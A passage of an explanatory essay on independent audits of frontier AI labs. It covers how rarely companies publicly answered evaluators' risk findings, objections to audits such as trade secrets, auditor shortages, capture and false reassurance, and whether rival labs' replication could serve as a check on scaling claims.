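*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked at 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

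The study counted only public responses that companies explicitly linked to the finding. Companies may have acted on some of the other 86% of warnings without announcing it, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company fixed a problem.

A lab's willingness to act on an audit's findings matters less for scaling claims than for safety. Usually only the company can fix a dangerous flaw in its model, but investors and legislators can stop relying on a scaling curve if an auditor finds that the lab left failed runs out of it. They can do that only if the finding is published, so publication rights matter even more for a scaling audit than for a safety audit.

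### Objections to audits

Labs worry most that an audit would expose trade secrets. That risk is real, but labs already face a similar one when their researchers change employers, as Kaplan did when he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. An auditor would know less than a senior researcher, and the contract could require a waiting period before the auditor works for a rival. OpenAI's protocols for assessors already include cooling-off periods.

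A second difficulty is finding enough qualified auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

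A scaling audit would need fewer specialists than a full safety audit. It would mainly need a statistician, an engineer who has trained large models, and an accountant who can trace computing bills. It could also take longer, because no release date would force the auditor to finish within days. But most people who have trained the largest models work for the labs or used to, so the engineer might well have a conflict of interest.

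Auditors can also become too friendly with the people they audit. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, warned Krywko that this could happen to evaluators who work alongside a lab's staff. Financial regulators face the same problem, and American rules require a public company's lead audit partners to rotate every five years. AI auditors could rotate too, though this is harder in a small field.

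A more serious objection is that an audit can give false reassurance. The auditor EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of the company's reported cash did not exist. For part of that time, EY relied on documents from a trustee without getting confirmation directly from the bank. Investors were arguably worse off than with no audit, because EY's approval made journalists' accusations easier to dismiss.

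An AI audit could mislead in the same way if it relied on records supplied by the lab, or if readers took a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Auditors can reduce the second risk by stating the audit's limits next to its conclusion. They can do little to stop a lab from advertising the audit without mentioning those limits, unless the contract forbids it.

The cost of an audit is mainly a problem for small developers. A project such as Marin could hardly afford even a limited audit, which might cost $300,000 or more. But Marin publishes its forecasts and logs, so outsiders can do much of the checking for free.

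### Replication and rival labs

Marin's example suggests a more basic objection to audits: open replication and competition might be a better check. The researchers who corrected OpenAI's and DeepMind's early scaling laws didn't need either lab's permission, and the labs' lawyers couldn't redact their results.

Permission also matters for testing finished models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments. Of the 15 dated between March 2023 and September 2026, only three had no company involvement. All three were of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

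Replication should be the main check on general scientific claims, such as the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. It works less well for a lab's prediction about its own next model. A rival uses different training methods and data, so it can get a different scaling curve without either lab being wrong. Replicating a frontier run could also cost over $100 million, and it wouldn't reveal any runs the first lab left out of its published results.

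Replication can be slow too. Each of those early corrections took about two years, even with published methods or data to work from.

Rivals can check a specific number from a lab only if the lab cooperates. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to run its loss test, and the result did not confirm any of OpenAI's figures.
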